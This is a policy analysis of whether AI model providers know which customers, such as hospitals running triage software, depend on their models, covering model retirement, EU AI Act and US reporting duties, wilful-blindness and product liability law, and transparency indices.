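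Letting customers stay on old versions also leaves them with faults that newer versions have fixed. Suppose a provider trains a new model that no longer confuses micrograms with milligrams. A vendor pinned to the old snapshot keeps the fault until it upgrades. If the provider forces the upgrade next week, it removes the fault but puts a model the vendor hasn't tested into every ward that uses the software. To choose well, the provider would need to know how often the software handles doses and how long the vendor needs for testing. Misuse is easier to deal with because the provider can apply a new filter to pinned customers immediately.

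Version metadata shows a provider which models its customers use, but not whether they can easily switch. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by API key and model, so it can evidently see which accounts still use an old snapshot. OpenAI must also track usage by version, because it retired o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT for "limited usage", according to its *Model release notes*. But the few users still on an old model may be the ones who can't easily switch.

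An account that uses a snapshot until the day it is retired might belong to a hospital that is still testing the replacement, or to someone who forgot about a script. Request patterns can help the provider tell them apart. A customer that sends the same cases to both versions for six weeks is probably testing. One that asks to pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown almost certainly depends on the old version. If an account's requests keep failing for days after the shutdown, either nobody is checking the output or somebody urgently needs help.

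Claude Opus 4.5 retires on January 22, 2027, and Anthropic could use the retirement to test whether usage metadata shows which customers depend on a model. In the final week, it could contact a random sample of the accounts still using the model and ask what their software does and what would happen if the software stopped. If nearly all of them were running forgotten scripts, late use would be a poor sign of dependence. If many belonged to hospitals or utilities, Anthropic could call such customers before every retirement.

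## Legal duties to report use back to the provider

The law doesn't make Anthropic's customers tell it what they use its models for, so Anthropic has to contact them before it retires each model. The European Union's AI Act probably comes closest to requiring such reports. It makes hospitals, software vendors and model providers give each other a good deal of information, but no article requires a hospital or a vendor to tell the model's provider what it uses the model for.

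### Two kinds of provider

The AI Act uses "provider" both for a company that develops a general-purpose AI model (its term for a foundation model) and for one that develops a finished AI system, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*. If the triage vendor from the earlier example used Claude and sold its software in Europe, Anthropic would be the model's provider and the vendor would be the system's provider. Where the Act requires a deployer, such as the hospital group, to inform "the provider", the term refers to the vendor, and Anthropic may not be told.

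Most of the relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of these includes systems for triaging emergency patients, hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure.

Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A hospital could become a provider unintentionally in this way if its IT department set up an ordinary chatbot to rank emergency patients. The chatbot's maker would then have to help the hospital comply, for example by describing known failures, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A request for help would reveal the new use to the maker, but the hospital might not realise that it needed to ask.

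### What the vendor learns about the model

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires model providers to give companies that intend to build on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. An annex requires the documentation to describe the types of system into which the model can be integrated. Anthropic could meet that requirement by writing that Claude can be integrated into healthcare software, without knowing whether any hospital uses Claude.

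Intermediaries pass these documents on. DataRobot sells a platform for building AI applications. Its *AI Policy* (2026) lists the models the company offers, with links to their providers' technical documents, copyright policies and training data summaries. For Claude on Amazon Bedrock, it lists Amazon's terms as well as Anthropic's. Anthropic learns almost nothing about a vendor, even though the vendor can learn a lot about Claude by following these links.

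Article 25 might, as a side effect, give model providers some information about downstream use. It requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and each company that supplies a model, tool or service used in it. The agreement specifies the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. The triage vendor would find it hard to negotiate such an agreement with Anthropic without revealing that it was building a high-risk system.

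In July 2026, the EU strengthened this rule through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, which added AI models to the article's list of supplies and made breaches punishable by fines. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* had reported these changes during the negotiations. The maximum fine for most companies is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

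But the vendor may not have a contract with Anthropic. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that a vendor may not know all the companies upstream, and that those companies may not know their products are part of a high-risk system. Schnurr therefore recommends that the duties follow existing contracts. A vendor that used Bedrock would make its agreement with Amazon, and Amazon would get whatever it needed from Anthropic. This is practical, but Amazon might answer the vendor's questions from documents it already had, and then Anthropic still wouldn't hear about the hospitals.

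Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, out of concern that they might otherwise withdraw from fields such as medical treatment, where AI could do a lot of good. This would not apply if a supplier knew about a particular use and had accepted it, which would give suppliers a reason not to ask about uses. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the project. Both have an interest in narrow duties, though the paper states that its conclusions are the author's own.

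### What the hospital tells the vendor

Deployers have to report problems, but not to the foundation model's provider. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a hospital that uses triage software built on a foundation model must monitor the software and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think that normal use could endanger patients, it must tell the software's vendor or distributor, as well as the national authority, and stop using the software.

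Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life, including data from hospitals. The vendor may end up knowing more than anyone else about how Claude performs in triage, but it doesn't have to send Anthropic its findings. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template. The template could easily include lines for the model's name and the date the vendor last told the model's provider about the use.

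The Act also provides for an EU database of high-risk systems, with a description of each system's purpose. It doesn't require entries to name the model a system is built on, so model providers can't rely on the database to find systems that use their models.

### Which dates moved

The Digital Omnibus, which came into force on July 27, 2026, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, except for one provision about guidelines. These sections define which systems are high-risk, set requirements for them, and include Articles 25 and 26. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from August 2, 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are, or are safety components of, certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Triage software could fall into both groups, and the amendment sets no separate date for that case.

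| Article | Who informs whom | Subject | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | Model provider informs the vendor | The model's abilities and limits | August 2, 2025 |
| 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk informs the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | August 2, 2025 |
| 25 | Model's supplier informs the vendor, under a written agreement | What the vendor needs to comply | December 2027 or August 2028 |
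| 26 | Hospital informs the vendor and the authorities | Risks and serious incidents | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 72 | Vendor collects data from hospitals and other sources | Performance in use | August 2, 2026, on paper |
| 73 | Vendor informs the national authority, which informs the Commission | Serious incidents | August 2, 2026, on paper |

Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, and their application dates didn't change. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026 as that article's application date. But both articles apply to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A vendor could reasonably argue that it has nothing to report under either article yet.

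A vendor that sells its first copy before the relevant date can keep selling the same software to new hospitals without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030. The amendment doesn't specify whether replacing one Claude version with another counts as a significant change. If such a replacement doesn't count, software already on sale in 2027 could run on successive new models without its vendor ever having to file an incident report under the Act.

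### After a patient dies

Suppose that in March 2028 the triage software ranks a man with chest pain as non-urgent, and he dies in the waiting room. The vendor had redesigned the software that January, so the new rules apply. Articles 26 and 73 then require four things:

1. The hospital tells the vendor immediately once it has identified the death as a serious incident, then tells any importer or distributor and the national authority. If it can't reach the vendor, it has to make the vendor's report itself.
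2. The vendor reports to the national authority as soon as it suspects that the software caused the death, and no later than 10 days after learning of the incident. (The limit is 15 days for most other serious incidents and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.)
3. The authority notifies the Commission immediately and takes appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.
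4. The vendor investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the fault. It must tell the authorities before it alters the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

None of these steps involves Anthropic. If the vendor doesn't tell Anthropic about the death, Anthropic could change a safety filter or retire the snapshot during the investigation, and nobody could then repeat the request that produced the ranking. The European Commission's *Article 73* restricts changes by the vendor, which doesn't control the model.

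The vendor may well contact Anthropic anyway for help finding the cause, but it may never do so if it thinks the fault lies in its own instructions to the model. Schnurr notes that Article 73 doesn't require companies in the supply chain to cooperate in an investigation, so a supplier's duty to help depends on the agreement under Article 25. Other vendors that use the same model may not hear about the death either, though Schnurr suggests that suppliers should share information about incidents in other systems that use their products.

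The triage software is probably also a medical device. If so, Article 73 covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and the vendor must instead report the death to the authorities under the EU's medical device rules. Those rules don't require the vendor to tell the model's supplier.

If Anthropic itself built and sold a hiring tool based on Claude, it would be the provider of both the model and the system, so an employer would send an incident report directly to it. Anthropic would then have to report the incident to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

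### The Code of Practice

Model providers also have their own reporting duty. Article 55 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*) requires providers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on reporting under Article 73 does not cover these reports.

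The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, suggests that providers look for such incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Signatories also agree to make it easier for downstream companies and users to report incidents, for example by telling them where to send a report. For monitoring more generally, the Code mentions user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties, which are rewards for finding faults.

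act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that the Code is voluntary, but that the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories report details such as the dates and the resulting harm "to the best of the provider's knowledge". That limit is fair, but it means that a provider can fill in the form with very little information if its customers tell it nothing. The Code can make Anthropic offer the triage vendor a reporting form, but it can't make the vendor use it. It also asks signatories to look for incidents and systemic risks, not to list the hospitals that couldn't manage without their models.

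The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets a vendor that builds on a model complain if the model's provider has, for instance, failed to supply documentation. The vendor has to give its name and explain why it qualifies to complain, so the Commission would learn that it uses Claude, but the Commission handles complaints confidentially.

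### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include catastrophic harm, as well as theft of model weights or loss of control of a model if either leads to injury or death.

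Some of the incidents SB 53 covers could happen at a customer's site. But catastrophic harm under the law means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It must also have one of certain causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes human control, so a wrong triage ranking wouldn't qualify. Members of the public can report incidents to the state, but SB 53 doesn't require a hospital to report anything to the state or the developer.

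New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It also puts the reporting duty on large developers, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. It does not require companies that build on a model to report to its developer.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. It distinguishes companies that develop AI from companies that use it in their own products or services, and sets duties for "high-impact" uses in areas such as healthcare, energy and drinking water. A company unsure whether its product is high-impact can ask the science ministry. The ministry may learn about a high-impact use this way, but the Act contains no general duty to tell the model's developer.

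The American laws determine which companies they cover mainly by computing power and revenue. Bommasani and colleagues note that a law could also set its threshold by a model's downstream effects, measured by its number of users. That threshold would cover widely used models, but not necessarily those in the most critical uses.

### What US hospitals tell device makers

American hospitals already have a legal duty to report problems with their medical devices upstream. Congress imposed it in 1990 in response to a 1986 government audit, which found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that regulates medical devices.

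If an infusion pump may have contributed to a patient's death, the hospital has 10 working days to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer. If it may have contributed to a serious injury, the hospital tells the manufacturer, and contacts the FDA only if it doesn't know who made the pump. The manufacturer has to investigate and usually has 30 days to report to the FDA. It can then compare reports from hospitals that have no contact with each other and notice that the same model of pump has failed in all of them.

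Reporting is incomplete. In 2016 the FDA said that, of 17 hospitals inspected, some had failed to send required reports. Hospitals also don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. Still, the duty to report gives manufacturers information that they couldn't get from their sales records.

A separate rule lets the FDA order manufacturers of certain devices, such as pacemakers, to track where each one is, even if none has failed. Distributors and hospitals must send the manufacturer the details it needs to find patients quickly if it discovers a fault. This is a better model for tracking dependence on AI than incident reporting, because the manufacturer gets the information before anyone is hurt.

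These rules would need several changes to work for AI. The triage software would need a label naming the model, its exact version and its provider, because a ranking doesn't show who made the model the way a pump shows its maker's name. Reports would also have to go one company further up the supply chain. Device law mostly treats the maker of the finished product as the manufacturer, so a company that supplies a chip for a heart monitor doesn't normally receive hospitals' reports. An exact copy of the rules would send reports to the triage vendor, as the EU's rules already do. Lawmakers would have to require the vendor, and any cloud platform or router in between, to pass them on to Anthropic.

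To track use, the vendor could send a short report every three months listing the hospital groups that use the software, what the software does, and how long each group could manage without it.

### Trade secrets, cost and power

The return would give Anthropic the vendor's client list and a description of its product. This is a serious objection because some companies already fear that their model provider will compete with them. Schnurr proposes that suppliers send their most sensitive information to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of to the system's maker. The same arrangement could protect customers: a public body would hold the returns, tell Anthropic how many emergency departments relied on each model version, and forward Anthropic's warnings to those departments. Article 25 doesn't currently provide a legal basis for either of Schnurr's alternatives, so the EU would need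 to provide one for customers' returns too.

The burden of a reporting duty depends mostly on what must be reported. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, and a language model can give a slightly wrong answer many times a day. If every mistake counted, vendors would spend a lot of time on forms and providers would struggle to find the important reports. Schnurr similarly worries that vendors will send suppliers too many broad requests, which could delay answers to legitimate ones. A duty limited to deaths, serious injuries and failures of essential services would be much less burdensome, though it would miss some early signs of a fault.

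A provider could also misuse what it learned from these reports. If Anthropic knew that a hospital group using a vendor's product couldn't switch models for a year, it could charge the vendor more at the next renewal, or drop the vendor to avoid the risk of a lawsuit. Lawmakers could forbid providers to use the reports for sales or pricing, but a breach would be hard to prove. It would be safer for a public body to hold the names, as long as it could forward urgent warnings at any hour.

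Hospitals and vendors may also fear that a report will become evidence against them. US device law generally keeps a hospital's reports out of private lawsuits, unless the hospital knew the information was false. An AI reporting law would probably need similar protection, or people would report as little as they could.

The EU could use its records to check whether a new duty is necessary. National authorities will send the Commission vendors' reports of serious incidents, and model providers already have to report theirs to the AI Office. From 2028, officials could take each vendor report involving a general-purpose model and check whether the model's provider had reported the same incident. If it hadn't, they could ask when it first heard about the incident. If providers had usually heard within a few days, contracts and the Code would be working well enough for incidents. If many learned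 of a death only when officials asked, the EU would have good reason to make vendors forward hospitals' reports to providers.

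## Reasons not to look, and what providers disclose

A provider that learns of a patient's death may have to report it, and a lawyer may later ask how the provider responded. Companies therefore have a possible reason not to ask how customers use their models, since they seem to avoid both problems if they never hear of the death. This reason applies only where the law accepts ignorance as an excuse.

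### Wilful blindness and the copied fryer

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, US courts don't let people deny knowing something if they deliberately avoided the proof. The Supreme Court set out the doctrine's two requirements in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), which is available on FindLaw.

SEB, a French company, had a US patent on a fryer whose outside stayed cool. In 1997 its American competitor Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him whose fryer it had copied. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began selling.

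SEB later sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent, a claim that requires the defendant to have known of the infringement. SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam told Pentalpha about an earlier lawsuit. The Court ruled for SEB anyway, with one justice dissenting. It held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning it. Pentalpha had chosen to copy an overseas fryer without US markings and had not told its own lawyer about the copying, which was strong evidence against it.

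The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that test because a known risk can be much less than a high probability, and because indifference doesn't require any effort to avoid knowing. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) points out that the Court's standard could also apply to all federal criminal cases that depend on what the defendant knew.

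A provider with no form on which the triage vendor could describe its software has failed to ask, but that alone isn't a deliberate step to avoid the answer. The provider would look much more like Pentalpha if a salesperson noted that a hospital was skipping the nurse's check, and a manager then told staff to stop writing such things down. Zero data retention (ZDR) is harder to classify because it keeps information from the provider, but customers ask for it for their own reasons.

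The table shows how much ignorance helps under different legal standards, if a patient is harmed because the hospital skipped the check.

| Standard | What the other side has to show | Does not looking protect the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The provider knew about the skipped check | Often |
| Wilful blindness | It thought a skipped check highly likely and took steps to avoid confirming it | Not if it took such steps |
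| Recklessness | It knew of a substantial and unjustified risk | Not if it already knew of the risk |
| Negligence | It should have known of the risk | Not if a careful provider would have looked |
| Strict liability | The product was defective and caused the harm | No |

The doctrine of wilful blindness matters only where a law requires knowledge, as laws against helping a criminal often do. Supplying a model to an emergency department that has no backup isn't generally an offence, so the doctrine gives providers little reason to find out who depends on them.

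### A duty to report without a duty to search

Under US law, an online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and faces large fines if it knowingly and wilfully fails to do so. But the statute expressly doesn't require the service to search for the material. If the government compelled such searches, courts might treat the companies as government agents, and defendants could argue that the evidence came from a warrantless search.

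A service that never searches therefore has much less to report. Even so, OpenAI scans images and files for this material regardless of the customer's data retention terms. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that providers report such material, whether users upload it or generate it with AI, but that nobody outside the providers knows how common other kinds of misuse are.

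Providers probably search for child sexual abuse material because software can easily match known images, few honest customers object, and a scandal would be disastrous. Most of these reasons don't apply to dependence on a model. Image matching cannot identify a hospital that has no fallback, and a triage system that is working normally doesn't make the news.

### When looking pays

A provider has a financial reason to look into how customers use its model when:

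*value of prevention + liability avoided > monitoring cost + lost sales + liability that knowledge adds*

The value of prevention is what the provider gains by stopping an attack or a failure, such as avoiding bad publicity. The liability avoided is the expected cost of lawsuits the provider would have faced if it hadn't looked. The liability that knowledge adds comes from lawsuits that succeed only because the provider knew about a danger and did too little.

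Suppose a provider is deciding whether to ask every business customer which critical services rely on its model. It expects to gain $3 million a year from prevention and $4 million from avoided liability. But the work would cost $2 million, the provider would lose $5 million in profit from customers who dislike the questions, and it would take on $4 million in added liability. The total loss of $11 million exceeds the $7 million gain, so the provider doesn't ask.

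If every competitor asks the same questions, annoyed customers have nowhere better to go, and the lost profit falls to $500,000. The total cost is then $6.5 million, which makes asking worthwhile. A rule that applied to all providers could therefore have this effect even if the regulator never fined anyone.

The calculation leaves out most of the harm to other people. If the triage software fails, patients and hospitals bear the worst of it, and the provider's contract may limit what it owes the vendor to a year's fees. A provider could reasonably decide that asking doesn't pay, even if the answers would be worth far more than $11 million to everyone combined. This problem is probably smaller for misuse, because reporters and regulators would contact Anthropic about a cyberattack carried out with Claude, while hospitals with failed triage software would call the vendor.

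### How liability law may change the calculation

The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that its maker knew about the defect or was careless.

If the triage software harmed a patient because the model misread a dose, the patient could sue the vendor, and also the model's provider if the model was a defective component of the software. A model reached through an API probably counts as a component, because the directive includes digital services that a product needs to perform its functions, but courts haven't settled this.

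The directive increases the liability a provider can avoid by looking, because ignorance is no defence. It should also reduce the liability that knowledge adds, since the patient doesn't have to prove that the provider knew about the defect. A maker can usually argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the science of the time, but this defence depends on what science could reveal, not on what the company knew.

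Other parts of the directive may discourage providers from looking at how their models are used. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and a company that refuses faces a presumption that its product was defective. Keeping detailed notes on hospitals gives a provider more to hand over. A component's maker also escapes liability if the defect came from the design of the finished product, so a provider may prefer to leave that design entirely to the vendor.

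The directive entitles people to compensation for death, injury and damage to private property or data, but it doesn't cover a hospital group's business losses during an outage. It therefore gives providers a stronger reason to look for faults than to find out who couldn't manage without the model.

American law is less settled and varies by state. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, including product liability claims. The plaintiff was the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself. The judge also kept Google in the case, partly because the mother had plausibly alleged that Google played a substantial part in integrating its models into the product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial.

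The ruling reflects a wider American rule about components. The maker of a sound component is generally liable for a defective finished product only if it took a substantial part in integrating the component and the integration caused the defect. A provider that helps the triage vendor design the step that pages a doctor could take on liability that it would avoid by just selling access. A cautious company lawyer might also advise against asking what the software does, even though asking isn't the same as helping to design it.

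Monitoring records can also become evidence. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and that the company failed to step in. If courts punish only providers that ignored their own flags, some providers may create fewer flags. That won't protect them if courts also punish providers that could easily have spotted the danger but didn't look, and they will have to act on what they flag.

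### Anthropic's retention rule as a test

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule is a rare case where outsiders can see how a company weighed the decision to look. Anthropic admitted that it could lose business if competitors didn't adopt the same rule. Soon after OpenAI offered customers the opposite policy, Anthropic let them hold the records themselves. The inequality predicts this response when a competitor makes looking more expensive.

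But a company that wanted to stay ignorant would probably not have made the rule, and Anthropic had been preparing for it. Anthropic says that by April 2, 2026, it had completed an internal report on how changes to its retention policies could improve its safeguards. It had set itself this task in its public safety roadmap, more than two months before the rule took effect.

OpenAI's choice to keep less data doesn't show that it cared less about safety, either. Axios reports that, one day before previewing its zero-retention system, OpenAI said it had paused some work on training new models to deal with safety concerns. Pausing training delays new models, and a company that wanted only to please customers would have had little reason to do it.

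Privacy law gives providers a separate reason not to look. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars companies from collecting more personal data than their purpose requires. A supplier that processes personal data on a customer's instructions also can't freely use it for its own purposes. These rules would restrict a provider that wanted to search patients' records for signs of dependence, but they wouldn't stop it from asking the vendor what the software does.

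Customers have their own reasons for not wanting providers to look, separate from the provider's legal risk. Snowflake, a data company that Anthropic quotes, says it promises confidentiality to every customer. Other companies Anthropic quotes wanted to protect their code or their clients' legal work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because the retention rule would have exposed its private questions.

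The evidence best fits a company that wanted to see misuse but compromised when doing so meant giving up more. None of it shows that Anthropic avoided knowledge to limit its liability. It also has little bearing on dependence, because Anthropic could ask customers about fallbacks without storing any prompts. Anthropic uses a form to ask Bedrock customers what they will use its models for, which a company trying to avoid knowledge wouldn't want to know. It doesn't ask them what would happen if the model became unavailable. A simple explanation is that providers would gain too little from the answer to bother asking.

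### What the Transparency Index measures

Outsiders can't read providers' internal records, so they have mostly judged providers by what they publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator on which a company discloses enough. The indicators cover how a company builds its main model, the model itself, and what happens after release. One is for disclosing the five biggest outside products or services that use the model, and another is for disclosing the company's five largest government contracts.

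The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven prepared reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on six others, using an AI agent to help search for public information. Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 answers and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by an average of 9.7 points.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The fall partly reflects a harder test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and some companies were new to the index. However, seven of the nine companies that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 editions scored lower. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

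The table gives the overall scores of nine companies and the percentage of points each received in four areas related to downstream use. The averages are for all 13 companies.

| Company | Overall score | Usage data | Impact | Monitoring after release | Usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 80% | 86% | 100% | 80% |
| Writer | 72 | 100% | 86% | 86% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 60% | 29% | 57% | 100% |
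| Google | 41 | 0% | 29% | 43% | 80% |
| Amazon | 39 | 20% | 0% | 57% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 20% | 14% | 71% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Meta | 31 | 0% | 14% | 29% | 40% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Average | 41 | 25% | 29% | 43% | 69% |

Usage data covers the amount, type and location of use, and how long the company keeps data. Impact covers the products and organisations that use the model, so it is the index's closest measure of dependence. The monitoring indicators include whether the company reports misuse and security incidents, and whether it pays outsiders to find flaws.

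Companies publish their usage rules much more readily than information about how people use their models and the impact. All 13 say which uses they permit and prohibit, but none gives detailed figures on how much people use its main model. Anthropic received every point for its usage policy but only two of seven for impact. OpenAI received five of seven for monitoring and one of seven for impact.

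The pattern may partly reflect fear of lawsuits. Every company publishes its terms of use, which can help it defend itself in court. Only four published pre-release risk evaluations when they released their models. The index suggests that publishing risks could expose companies to more lawsuits, whereas publishing a model's capabilities helps sell it. Businesses that buy models also want more information than consumers do, which may be why the three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to other businesses.

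### Ignorance and secrecy can get the same score

The score measures what a company publishes, so a provider that knows which hospitals use its model but doesn't publish the list gets no point for it, just like a provider that doesn't know.

Other facts sometimes show whether a provider lacks information or is withholding it. Amazon received no points for impact for its Nova Premier model, but it sells the model through its own cloud platform and bills customers for it, so it must at least know which accounts use the model most. Its zero on that question therefore reflects secrecy, although Amazon may still not know what those accounts do with the model's answers.

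OpenAI disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024 about how it enforces its usage policy. In 2024 it cited its description of a system of classifiers and human reviewers that could lead to warnings, suspensions and bans, and said it investigated unusual API traffic. For o3 in 2025, the index found a much sparser account, which mentioned that the model could refuse to generate some images. The shorter account didn't mean OpenAI had stopped enforcing its rules, and in 2026 it built a more elaborate monitoring system.

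Companies' explanations for not disclosing information can also help show whether they have it. For 27 of the indicators, Anthropic's entry lists the information as proprietary, which implies that Anthropic has at least some of it. Google cites trade secrets for several omissions, but it also says that some distribution channels and downstream effects are hard to measure. The second explanation suggests that Google may not have the information, although a company that wanted to keep it secret could say the same thing.

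IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, say that the companies deploying their models don't give them key information about how much people use the models and for what. Both still score very well on usage data, because a company can earn a point on the index by saying that it lacks some information and naming the party that has it. This is fair, since nobody can publish information they don't have, and regulators can learn from the disclosure whom to ask next. But Writer's 100% score therefore doesn't show that it knows how its customers use its models.

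A company can even earn a point by saying that it doesn't collect something. One indicator in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* asks which usage data the company trains its models on. IBM received the point for answering that it doesn't collect prompts from its watsonx business platform to train its Granite models. That answer is useful to a bank that wants to keep its prompts private. A scoring system that rewarded only companies with more data would penalise IBM for respecting that wish.

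### Partnership on AI's review and other measures

Partnership on AI rates how far companies have progressed instead of giving each a score. Its April 2026 review covers 13 organisations, including Microsoft, Cohere and Stability AI, which the Transparency Index doesn't score. The reviewers divided four practices into 19 smaller activities and examined more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*).

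The practices are sharing information about usage, supporting research on societal effects, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. Partnership on AI developed them with working groups and a workshop for its earlier report, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*.

The leading companies made significant progress on usage information and moderate progress on the other three practices. The rest made only limited progress on reporting incidents. (For usage information, the review's summary rates them "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another.)

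Partnership on AI also concludes that providers that host their own services can track how and why people use their models without compromising privacy. This makes it harder for those providers to cite privacy as the reason they know nothing about usage in general. The conclusion doesn't apply to developers of models that others download and run, and the review finds that practical difficulties have reduced reporting on open models.

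The review also finds that providers put more effort into gathering feedback on security risks than on broader safety concerns. They voluntarily report some security incidents but often overlook wider harms to users and society. For example, a hospital that found a way to steal data through Claude would probably get a provider's attention more easily than one whose nurses had forgotten how to sort patients by hand.

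Two newer efforts add little on this point so far. Partnership on AI has launched a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations document their work and track their progress. It could collect useful examples, but organisations reporting on themselves can also choose what to leave out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers the Transparency Index and a separate Openness Index. It also reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The increase could come from more harm, wider use of AI or better reporting. The database also wouldn't include a fault in triage software that nobody recognised as an AI problem.

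An auditor with access to providers' records could find out how much of the missing information they have but keep private. The auditor would ask each provider, in confidence, for the index's lists of outside products, enterprise users and government contracts, and for any critical services it knew had no fallback, then compare the answers with the published record. If a provider had no answer, the auditor would read its sales forms, emails and legal advice to see whether staff had ever tried to find out. An unused form would suggest that nobody thought the answer was worth the effort. An instruction to remove the question because the answer might create liability would be much closer to what Pentalpha did with its lawyer.
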